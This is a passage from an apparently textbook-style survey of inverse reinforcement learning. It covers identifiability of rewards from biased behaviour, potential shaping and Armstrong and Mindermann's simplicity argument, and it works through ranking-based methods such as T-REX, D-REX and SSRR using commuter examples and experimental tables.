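The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10 for people with other biases, his inferences could be worse than if he had kept his prior. Alice's last decision, to go into the doughnut shop, shows how. Suppose she values the café at 10 and doughnuts at 5, and an observer considers these values and the reverse equally likely. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and no discounting, someone who prefers the café would choose doughnuts less than 1 per cent of the time. After this one choice, the observer gives the correct values a probability of 0.7 per cent. An observer who adds hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 expects her to choose doughnuts at that point under either set of preferences, though with a higher probability if she prefers them. He lowers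 his probability for the correct values only to 39 per cent, and her earlier decision to pass up the nearer doughnut shop can raise it again.

An imperfect model of the bias can still be useful. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who knew the type of bias but was wrong about its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Assuming a related bias could also help. When the simulated person ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, an observer who assumed she discounted the future too steeply inferred her reward more accurately than one who assumed she was merely noisy.

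## What behaviour cannot determine about a person's reward

Even unlimited recordings of a person's behaviour may not be enough to determine her reward. Different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour, even when the observer knows how she turns a reward into actions. If he does not know this, he can make almost any reward fit by adjusting his account of her mistakes. Watching her in new environments often narrows down the reward when his model of how she acts is right, but it cannot separate her goals from her mistakes.

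### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose the commuter is behind the lorry two steps before her exit, with γ = 0.9. If she pulls out, she gets a reward of −1 for squeezing into the gap and then 2 for driving in the clear lane. If she stays, she gets 0 in both steps. Pulling out is therefore worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8 more than staying.

Now suppose she enjoys squeezing into the gap, which gives her a reward of 0.8, and gets nothing from the clear lane. Pulling out is again worth 0.8 more than staying. Both rewards predict the same choices, whether she is optimal or Boltzmann-rational, so no recording of this drive can show which reward she has.

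Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, turns one of these rewards into the other. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), the state's potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, the potential is 2 in the clear lane and zero everywhere else. Entering the clear lane adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which raises the reward from −1 to 0.8, and leaving it subtracts 2, which lowers the reward from 2 to 0. Shaping in effect gives the commuter extra reward early for reaching a good state and takes it back when she leaves. Over a whole drive these changes cancel, so the returns of all routes from the same starting state change by the same amount.

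The feasible reward set contains every reward compatible with the observed behaviour under a given behaviour model. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out the whole set for a demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy model. It consists of the rewards

R(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected value of v in the next state)

where v can be any function of the state. It represents how much the person expects to gain from that state onwards. The recordings reveal π but nothing about v, so one number per state remains free. With 100 states and five actions, a reward table has 500 entries, and the policy fixes only 400 of them.

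Setting v to zero everywhere gives a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability, divided by β. With β = 1, the commuter pulls out 69 per cent of the time, so this reward is −0.37 for pulling out and −1.17 for staying. Someone with this reward who ignored the future would behave exactly like a commuter who plans ahead.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that Boltzmann-rational behaviour leaves the same ambiguity. Optimal behaviour leaves more, because it shows which actions are best but not by how much.

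Most algorithms return one reward from the feasible set. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers do not generally agree on how to choose it. Some methods, such as Ng and Russell's, favour the reward that gives the best action the widest margin over the next-best, while others favour a reward that depends only on the state because it may transfer better. These rules can be convenient, but they provide no evidence about the person's actual reward.

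### When the ambiguity matters

An observer who only wants to compute a good policy for the same road can use any reward in the set. As Skalse and colleagues put it, an application tolerates an ambiguity if all the remaining rewards lead to the same result.

This tolerance may not hold on a new road. If pulling out there only puts a commuter behind another lorry, she should stay where she is if she dislikes tight gaps but still pull out if she enjoys them. An observer who inferred the wrong reward would give the commuter bad advice.

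This failure occurs because the observer stored a single number for pulling out, which includes a shaping reward given in advance for a clear lane that no longer follows. Shaping would do no harm if he knew the potentials and recalculated the shaping rewards for the new road. A reward that depends on the next state brings another ambiguity. Suppose the gap stays open nine times in ten when she pulls out. A reward of 1 if it stays open and −4 if it closes averages 0.5, and so does a reward of 0 if it stays open and 5 if it closes. Her behaviour depends only on the average. On a busier road where half the gaps close, the averages are −1.5 and 2.5.

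Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Wherever transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly can have any average in the new environment. The result holds only if the reward can vary freely with the next state, so an observer can avoid it by assuming that the reward depends only on the current state and action.

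### Observing more than one environment

The ambiguity arises because an action's value mixes its immediate reward with the rewards that follow, and a different discount factor changes the mixture. Write x for the commuter's reward for squeezing into the gap and y for her reward for the clear lane, with staying still worth nothing. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, she pulls out 69 per cent of the time, so

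x + 0.9y = 0.8

Suppose a second driver has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5, and pulls out half the time. Then x + 0.5y = 0, and the only solution that also satisfies the first driver's equation is x = −1 and y = 2. If both drivers enjoyed squeezing into gaps and got nothing from the clear lane, the second would also pull out 69 per cent of the time.

Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators with the same reward are enough to identify it, up to an added constant, if their discount factors or environments differ in the right way. Each state has two unknown values, one for each demonstrator, and each state-action pair gives one equation. The equations usually have a single solution if different actions have sufficiently different effects on the next state. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022)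 describes the case where this fails, in which some potential in one environment changes the reward in exactly the same way as another potential in the other environment.

Demonstrators whose discount factors differ only slightly may not be enough to determine the reward in practice. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.1 in the estimated value of pulling out changes the estimate of y by 0.25. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the same error changes it by 10. The observer must also know both discount factors and be sure that the drivers want the same things, which is difficult to establish for people. Watching one person on two different roads is easier to justify.

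If the demonstrator is optimal, the observer needs more environments because each one reveals only which actions are best. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies this case and distinguishes harmless ambiguities, such as the scale of the reward, from those that further experiments can remove. If the observer can choose any environments, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

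A deadline can resolve the ambiguity without a second environment. With one step left before her exit, the commuter has no time to enjoy the clear lane, so pulling out is worth −1 and she does it 27 per cent of the time. With two steps left, she does it 69 per cent of the time. The observer can infer x from the last step and then y from the step before. This works only if her reward stays the same throughout the drive, because behaviour is ambiguous again if the reward can change at every step.

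*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) analyses maximum-entropy demonstrators who act for a fixed number of steps. If each action has only one possible outcome and every trajectory starts from the same state, we can always infer from a person's behaviour how much she prefers one whole trajectory to another. This may be impossible when outcomes are random. Suppose the next state is completely random and her actions don't affect it. She might gain 10 units more reward in one state than in any other, but she can't act on this preference, so she behaves like someone who has none.

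Even when each action has a certain outcome, preferences over whole trajectories may not reveal the reward for each step. If a commuter can only alternate between home and work, adding 0.9 to her reward for each visit home and subtracting 1 from her reward for each visit to work cancel out under a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Cao and colleagues show that this ambiguity disappears if she starts at home, can choose to stay there for another step, and can reach every other state. The observer must also see enough steps before the deadline and know the reward for her final state.

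An observer can also ask a person to compare behaviours, for example whether she would rather squeeze into a gap with no clear lane to follow or do nothing. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the answers contain Boltzmann noise of known strength, unlimited comparisons between short pieces of behaviour determine the reward for every possible transition. Perfectly consistent answers reveal less because they show only which behaviour she prefers, while the error rate in noisy answers also shows how strongly she prefers it. The result therefore depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

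### Three agents who all pull out

So far the observer has known how the person turns her reward into behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who must also infer this. They describe a person by a reward and a behaviour model that includes all her biases and limitations. The observer sees only the policy that the two produce together.

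Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any policy. The proof is very short: for any policy, there is a behaviour model that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Three different agents could account for a commuter who always pulls out:

| Agent | Reward for pulling out | Reward for staying | How she chooses | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Pulls out |
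| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Pulls out |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit | Pulls out |

The same construction works for any policy, however complicated. The rational agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for everything else, the anti-rational agent gets the negative of that reward, and the indifferent agent follows the policy out of habit. Observing the person in more environments does not help distinguish the three descriptions, because the observer can extend each of them to cover the new environments.

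A navigation system that helps the commuter to pull out gives her what she wants if she is rational and the opposite if she is anti-rational, and makes no difference to her if she is indifferent. Regret is the gap between the return that an assistant achieves and the best possible return. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward compatible with the person's behaviour is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

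### Why simplicity does not settle it

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring a description's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program for the commuter's whole policy is 10,000 bits long. Any combination of reward and behaviour model that fits her behaviour also gives a program for the policy, because applying the model to the reward produces the policy. If the instruction to apply it takes 100 bits, no combination can be shorter than 9,900 bits. But the observer can build the indifferent agent by adding a few instructions to the policy's shortest program, for a total of perhaps 10,100 bits. The same is true of the rational and anti-rational agents in the table. The true combination can therefore be at most slightly simpler than these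 artificial ones.

Reversing both the reward and the way the person uses it also gives an opposite combination of nearly the same length as the true one. If she wants to get home early but plans badly, then in the opposite combination she wants to get home late but plans, badly, to get home early.

Although the two descriptions are nearly the same length, the small difference could matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves a description's probability for each extra bit. If the reversal takes ten more bits, the original is 1,024 times as probable. But this advantage depends on the programming language, and the reversal could be more probable in a language that makes it easier to find the lowest value than the highest. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof also assumes a reasonable language, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

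They argue that the combination people would find reasonable is much more complex than the artificial ones. It would have to specify the exact strength of each bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also cite evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and individuals, and even within one person over time.

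This claim is a conjecture, not a theorem. People's judgements vary, which shows that what they consider reasonable is hard to describe, but this is weaker evidence that a person's actual goals and biases are complex. Even if the conjecture is false, an observer who relies on simplicity has no strong reason to prefer the true combination of goals and biases to the artificial ones.

Other measures of simplicity are only slightly better. Counting a program's running time does not exclude the indifferent agent, because following a habit takes no longer than carrying out the policy. Requiring the reward and the behaviour model to be equally complex would exclude the agents in the table, but not an agent who follows a habit in some situations and pursues a reward in others.

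An observer can still predict behaviour under this argument. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up knows the person's whole policy, so can predict every action perfectly. Shah and colleagues found the same gap between predicting actions and inferring rewards in their experiments on learning biases, where the version that predicted actions best had inferred a nearly useless reward.

### Assumptions and evidence that can help

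People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot establish them. For example, an observer might assume that nobody consistently tries to make their own life worse. That would rule out the anti-rational commuter, even though her driving is consistent with that description.

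Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions will let an observer infer a person's preferences from enough data. One candidate is Shah and colleagues' assumption that people are close to optimal.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help identify their reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat it, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding, which fits two opposite goals. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he is ahead.

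If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code and see whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner. To do the same for a human Alice, the observer would have to know what the activity in her brain represents. He could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, or ask her what she wants. But her answer is also behaviour, so it helps only if he assumes that people usually describe their goals truthfully.

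A person who picks A over B 80 times out of 100 may prefer it mildly, by 1.39 units of reward, and choose with Boltzmann noise at β = 1. Or she may firmly prefer A but choose at random 40 per cent of the time, which gives 60 deliberate choices of A and 20 accidental ones. Both explanations give every sequence of choices the same probability, so a thousand more choices between A and B would not show which is right. Suppose an assistant could get her A instead of B, but only with effort from her that takes away 2 units of reward. The effort isn't worthwhile if her preference is mild, but it is if A is worth 10 units more to her than B. Known limits on biases, such as how often she chooses at random, can narrow the possibilities.

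The observer could measure her lapses by offering her an easy choice, such as £100 or £1. If she chooses at random 40 per cent of the time, she will take the £1 one time in five. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who values the difference at 7 units would take it about once in 1,100 choices. This test can support one explanation over the other, but it assumes that she wants the £100 and is equally careful in both kinds of choice.

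### Which errors in the behaviour model are harmless

No behaviour model describes a person perfectly, so the observer needs to know how inaccurate a model can be before it leads to the wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this question for an observer with unlimited data and a demonstrator whose policy does not change. Their looser standard of success requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and their stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters if a machine that uses the reward may not find the best policy.

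Two rewards rank all policies in the same order only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of three changes: potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between possible next states without changing the average. An error in the model of a person's behaviour is harmless if her actual behaviour is what the model would predict for a reward that ranks policies in the same order as hers.

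Under this rule, an observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice can use the wrong β without harm, as long as the true β is the same in every state. If β varies, for example because the commuter chooses more carefully on familiar roads, the order of the policies can change.

The looser standard allows many more errors. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise treats the most frequent action in each state as the best one, so he recovers the right optimal policies as long as the person's most frequent actions are exactly the optimal ones, whatever causes her other choices. A commuter who misses her exit once in 20 drives because her phone rings meets this condition, but one who cuts across lanes at the last moment nearly every morning and regrets it does not.

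Assuming perfect optimality leaves no such margin, because even a rare slip then counts as one of the person's best actions.

A better algorithm cannot repair these errors, because Skalse and Abate's results apply to the behaviour model itself. Their framework tests only whether the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines whether the inferred reward is still close to the true one, particularly under small changes to the observed policy and wrong values for the model's parameters.

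Small errors in the estimated policy distort the inferred reward most for rare actions. Suppose the commuter drives on the hard shoulder once in 10,000 opportunities, but labelling errors make it look like once in 100. The two policies differ by less than one percentage point, but under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the observer infers that using the shoulder is 4.6 units worse for her than waiting, when it is really 9.2 units worse. If the time saved by using the shoulder one morning were worth an extra 6 units to her, the observer would wrongly conclude that she wants to use it.

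A slightly wrong discount factor can reverse the inferred preference. The commuter's real discount factor is 0.9, and pulling out is worth 0.8 to her. An observer who assumes 0.89 accepts any reward x for squeezing into the gap and y for the clear lane that satisfy x + 0.89y = 0.8, such as x = 91.58 and y = −102. At her real discount factor, those rewards make pulling out worth 91.58 − 91.8 = −0.22, which implies that she should stay behind the lorry.

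This reversal requires a very large reward in one step and a very large penalty in the next. If the observer chose −1 for the gap instead, he would infer about 2.02 for the clear lane, which is almost exactly right. In this example, the preference reverses only if the inferred penalty for the clear lane exceeds 80. A prior that favours small rewards would make such an error unlikely, but the observer would then misjudge someone who accepts a large penalty now for a large reward later.

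## Learning from ranked or several imperfect demonstrators

The commuter may not know why she keeps cutting across to her exit, but she can usually tell which of two drives went better. Several methods use such comparisons without modelling the cause of her mistakes. They need demonstrations of differing quality and some outside information about which are better or how far each falls short of the best.

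### Fitting a reward to a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX). It starts from a set of trajectories that someone has ranked from worst to best and looks for a reward that gives the better trajectory of each pair a higher total. If R(τ) is the total reward along trajectory τ, the model gives the probability that trajectory j is better than trajectory i as

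P = exp R(τⱼ) / ( exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ) )

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, applied to whole trajectories. T-REX maximises the sum of log P over the ranked pairs. For a linear reward with feature totals f, the gradient for one pair is

(1 − P)(fⱼ − fᵢ)

Each update raises the weights of the features that the better trajectory has more of, and the change is largest for pairs that the current reward ranks in the wrong order.

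Suppose the commuter spends 12, 9 and 6 minutes behind lorries on three drives and ranks them from worst to best. With a starting weight of zero, P is 0.5 for every pair, and the gradient is 0.5 × (−3 − 3 − 6) = −6. A step of 0.01 times the gradient changes the weight on each minute behind a lorry to −0.06, and further steps make it more negative. Under this reward, a drive with no lorries scores higher than all three demonstrations. Maximum-entropy IRL matches the demonstrated totals, so the reward it fits to the same drives would produce a policy that spends nine minutes behind lorries on average.

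The feature totals come directly from the recordings, so fitting the reward requires no planner and no record of the demonstrator's actions. Reinforcement learning is used only afterwards, to train a policy on the fitted reward.

The fitted reward extrapolates well only if the features that separated good demonstrations from bad ones still matter in the same way outside the demonstrated range. If the commuter ranks drives at 80, 90 and 100 km/h from worst to best, a reward fitted as a linear function of speed will be higher still at 160, though she may find anything above 110 frightening.

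In a follow-up, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator. Her shortfall from the best possible return must exceed

ε_Φ + 2ε / (1 − γ)

where ε is the largest error of the fitted reward in any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference between the feature expectations of the trained policy and those of the optimal one. With γ = 0.9 and reward errors of up to 0.05, the second term alone is 1. The guarantee therefore covers poor demonstrators more easily than good ones.

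Rankings also give information about preferences that optimal behaviour does not. If the commuter always takes the motorway, her choices do not show whether she would prefer the side road or the route through town when the motorway is closed, but a ranking of one drive on each road does. For a linear reward, every correct comparison rules out the weights on one side of a plane. Brown and colleagues calculate that each random comparison halves the remaining weights, so seven would remove 99 per cent of them. Real comparisons rule out fewer when the demonstrations differ in similar ways.

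### Results with true and human rankings

Most of the T-REX demonstrations came from programs at successive stages of training, ranked by their true scores. Brown and colleagues varied the quality of the demonstrations in three simulated walking tasks, where the aim was to travel as far as possible.

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Program trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
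| HalfCheetah, weakest set | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, strongest set | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, weakest set | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Ant, weakest set | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant, strongest set | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

The policies also received a standard penalty for using too much force, so part of the reward came from the researchers. On the Ant task, the fitted reward correlated less well with the true reward, and the policy trained on the stronger demonstrations did far worse than the best of those demonstrations.

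Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations for each of eight Atari games and hid the score from the reward network. They then repeated the experiment with rankings from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who watched pairs of videos and chose the better performance. Six workers judged each pair, and the majority choice became the label.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking | Accuracy of human ranking |
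|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

With true rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. A cloning method that works without action labels did worse than the average demonstration in every game. However, the T-REX scores are the best of three training runs, and picking the best run requires knowing the true reward.

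High scores did not always mean that the reward was right. In Q*bert, the fitted reward predicted the scores of unseen games poorly, but the program still scored highly by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. For most games, T-REX also compared short clips, and the clip from the better game never started earlier than the clip from the worse one. This biases the method towards rewards that rise as a game goes on, which suits arcade games but would not suit a task in which progress can be lost.

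With human rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five games. The accuracy of the rankings does not explain the failures well, since T-REX succeeded on Beam Rider with 63 per cent of pairs in the right order and failed on Pong with 80 per cent. In a separate test on the Hopper, Brown and colleagues randomly swapped neighbouring trajectories in the ranking, and T-REX tolerated errors in about 15 per cent of pairs. These swaps are a mild form of error because they mostly confuse trajectories of similar quality and do not favour any particular feature.

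Brown and colleagues also used recordings of human novices, ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best human score in Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It fell short in Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600) and Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360). These last two games, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several objectives.

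### Rankings made by adding noise

Ranking demonstrations is tedious, and many recordings are unranked. Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), from Brown and colleagues' follow-up, generates its own rankings. It clones the demonstrator's policy, then runs the clone with increasing noise, replacing a share η of its actions with random ones. It ranks the trajectories by noise level, with the least noisy as the best, and passes them to T-REX. T-REX then gives positive weights to features that become less common as the noise grows and negative weights to those that become more common.

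D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. It raised the return in HalfCheetah from 188 to 973 and the score in Breakout from 59 to 95, but in Pong the score fell from 14 to −9.5. Its score of 22,544 in Q*bert came from a known loophole in the game. Brown and colleagues trained another program that earned one point for every time step, to check that D-REX's reward did more than encourage survival. D-REX did better than this program in every game except Pong. The demonstrators were partially trained programs, and the figures are again the best of three runs.

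The method assumes that noise makes behaviour worse. Suppose the clone takes the best action with probability q, and there are A actions to choose from. According to Brown and colleagues' analysis, the expected share of wrong actions is

(1 − q)(1 − η) + η(A − 1)/A

D-REX assumes that there are many possible actions, so a random one is almost always wrong. When there are few, noise can improve behaviour. Suppose a commuter can either move over early for her exit or cut across late, and moving over early is the right choice. If she does so on only one morning in ten, she chooses wrongly 90 per cent of the time without noise, but only 50 per cent of the time when she chooses at random. D-REX would still rank the noisier drives as worse and conclude that moving over early is bad. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also cautions that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex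 domains.

### Using the amount of noise

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, found another fault in D-REX, which is that it uses only the order of the noise levels. Take three trajectories with increasing noise and total rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃. If r₁ and r₃ are fixed, the terms of the ranking objective that involve r₂ are

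log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₃)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The two terms are mirror images, so their sum is largest when r₂ lies exactly halfway between r₁ and r₃. Noise levels of 0, 1 and 100 per cent therefore produce the same three rewards as levels of 0, 50 and 100 per cent, although 1 per cent noise may do almost no damage.

Chen and colleagues measured how performance falls as noise increases in five Atari games and five simulated control tasks. A sigmoid, which is an S-shaped curve, fitted the results with an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.812 for the relationship that D-REX assumes.

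Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), fits this curve without access to the true reward. It first runs adversarial IRL on the demonstrations to get a provisional reward and policy. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy trajectories with the provisional reward and fits a sigmoid to the scores. Finally, it trains a new reward network so that each trajectory's total reward matches the curve's value at that trajectory's noise level. Since the provisional reward is unreliable for behaviour absent from its training, Chen and colleagues also add noise during adversarial IRL, a variant they call Noisy-AIRL.

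| Correlation with the true reward | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-REX with a cloned policy | 0.845 | −0.023 | 0.621 |
| D-REX with Noisy-AIRL trajectories | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.199 |
| SSRR with a cloned policy | 0.883 | −0.050 | 0.649 |
| SSRR with Noisy-AIRL trajectories | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

Most of the gain on the Hopper comes from better trajectories, since D-REX improves almost as much when it uses them. On the Ant, only the combination works well. Policies trained on the SSRR rewards earned 2.6 to 3.4 times as much reward as the average demonstration, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. For each method, Chen and colleagues chose the best of five fitted rewards by its correlation with the true reward, which a user would not know.

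The researchers also taught a robot arm to play a topspin stroke in table tennis by guiding it through five weak strokes. Counting only successful strokes, the trained policy returned the ball 32 per cent faster than the demonstrations, and the ball's downward acceleration, a sign of topspin, was 14 per cent higher. The policy succeeded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for adversarial IRL alone.

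SSRR corrects the size of the steps between noise levels, but it still assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour is better than a noisy copy of it, so it would misread the late exits just as D-REX does.

### Experts of known suboptimality

A ranking shows which demonstrator did better, but not by how much. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, study an observer who watches one optimal expert and several weaker ones. For each weaker expert, the observer knows a number ξ, an upper bound on how much worse that expert does than the optimal one from any starting state.

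Suppose the optimal expert always pulls out from behind the lorry, so the value of pulling out minus the value of staying is at least zero. A second driver never pulls out, and the observer knows that he loses at most 0.2 in value by staying. The difference is therefore between 0 and 0.2, so pulling out would not be worth an extra risk that lowers its value by 0.3. If the second driver stayed behind the lorry only 40 per cent of the time, with the same bound on his loss, the difference could be as large as 0.5, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

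The feasible reward set shrinks most when the weaker experts behave very differently from the optimal one but earn nearly as much reward. An expert who behaves identically to the optimal one adds no information, and neither does one whose suboptimality bound is so loose that every reward satisfies it. The constraints apply only to actions that a weaker expert takes and the optimal one never does, and they don't reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping. Poiani and colleagues also prove that estimating this smaller set from samples is statistically harder than estimating the set for one expert.

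### Recovering rewards without an optimal demonstrator

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do not assume an optimal expert. Each demonstrator k has a declared bound εₖ on how far their return falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their bounds. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Because the conditions are linear, a standard linear program can search the set.

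The size of a bound is meaningful only if the reward has a fixed scale, so Kim and colleagues require the rewards of all state-action pairs to be non-negative and sum to one. They describe behaviour by its occupancy d, the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each pair. They measure the remaining error as the largest shortfall of the truly optimal behaviour d* under any reward still in the set. Even a constant reward counts as a success by this measure, although it contains no information about anyone's preferences.

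Both of their guarantees assume that the declared bounds do not rule out the true reward. The first depends on closeness to optimal behaviour:

largest shortfall of d* ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

where d and ε can be any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancies and bounds. If the average occupancy differs from the optimal one by 0.1 in total and the average bound is 0.05, optimal behaviour falls at most 0.15 short under any remaining reward. Opposite mistakes can cancel in the average occupancy, but the bounds do not cancel.

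The second guarantee does not need any demonstrator to be close to optimal. It limits the largest shortfall to δ if, for every wrong reward that makes d* fall short by more than δ, some correct reward and some demonstrator meet two conditions. Under the correct reward, the gap between the demonstrator and optimal behaviour must be within δ of her declared bound. Under the wrong reward, that gap must be larger than it is under the correct one. The gap under the wrong reward then exceeds her bound, which rules that reward out.

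For example, suppose the true rewards for the motorway, the side road and the route through town are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30. A driver who always takes the side road loses 0.20, which equals the bound she declared. A wrong reward of 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55 makes the town route best and raises the motorway's lead over the side road to 0.25. Under this reward the side-road driver would lose 0.45, which exceeds her bound, so the method discards it even though nobody has demonstrated the motorway.

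The requirement is stricter than sufficient coverage, which is how Kim and colleagues describe it. If we add a driver who always takes the town route, also with a bound of 0.20, a reward of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 makes both drivers optimal. That reward is therefore not ruled out, although it gives the motorway zero. No demonstrator could meet the second condition for a reward that is positive only for things the optimal driver never does. Under such a reward, the optimal driver's lead over any other driver is at most zero, while under a correct reward it is at least zero. The guarantee therefore needs a δ large enough to exclude such rewards, but in a single choice between roads, a δ that large makes the guarantee vacuous.

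Since many rewards remain, Kim and colleagues select the one under which the average demonstrator most outperforms a poor baseline policy. They tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator used only the shortcuts they knew. When the demonstrators knew from one to 20 shortcuts, the shortfall of optimal behaviour under the selected reward fell from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with all 20. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell from 0.594 to 0.330. When each demonstrator knew a single, different shortcut, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy.

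This is good evidence that the method can combine partial knowledge, but at least one demonstrator showed each correct action in the grid. If the demonstrators were the side-road and town drivers and the baseline were random choice, the same selection rule would pick a reward function that assigns zero to the motorway. The experiment also tested only the selected reward, whereas the guarantees apply to the whole set of rewards.

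In a second experiment, a language model learned to score solutions to arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. With the new method, the model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent with maximum entropy and 50 per cent for guessing. However, the new method was also given a baseline solution with "unknown" in place of every tool, which showed it the mistake that the demonstrators made.

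Kim and colleagues also show that correct rankings can produce a wrong reward. In a simplified version of their example, the motorway is best, the side road second and the town route worst. The observer has two side-road drives and one motorway drive, and knows only that each is better than a drive through town. If the rewards are non-negative and sum to one, the ranking objective puts all the reward on the side road, because the side road wins two comparisons and the motorway only one. T-REX would normally compare every pair, and adding the comparisons between the motorway and the side road moves all the reward to the motorway.

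The declared bounds are the hardest thing to obtain when the demonstrators are people, because an observer must already know a good deal about a person's reward to know how much she loses by her mistakes. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data, which they call a heuristic.

### When every demonstrator has the same bias

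Demonstrators of varied quality are not enough to recover the reward if they all err in the same direction. Suppose three commuters value each minute saved at 1 and each last-second lane change at −1. All three are tempted to overtake once more, and each makes one last-second lane change for every two minutes saved.

| Drive | Minutes saved | Last-second lane changes | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
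| First | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 6 | 3 | 3 |

A correct ranking puts the third drive first. The differences between the drives are (2, 1), (2, 1) and (4, 2), so T-REX's gradient from zero is 0.5 × (8, 4) = (4, 2). Because all three differences point in the same direction, further steps keep the weights in a two-to-one ratio. The fitted reward therefore gives last-second lane changes a positive weight, as if the commuters enjoyed them. With weights of 2 and 1, it gives the third drive a score of 15 and a calm drive that saves five minutes a score of 10. The commuters' own reward ranks the calm drive higher, with a score of 5 against 3.

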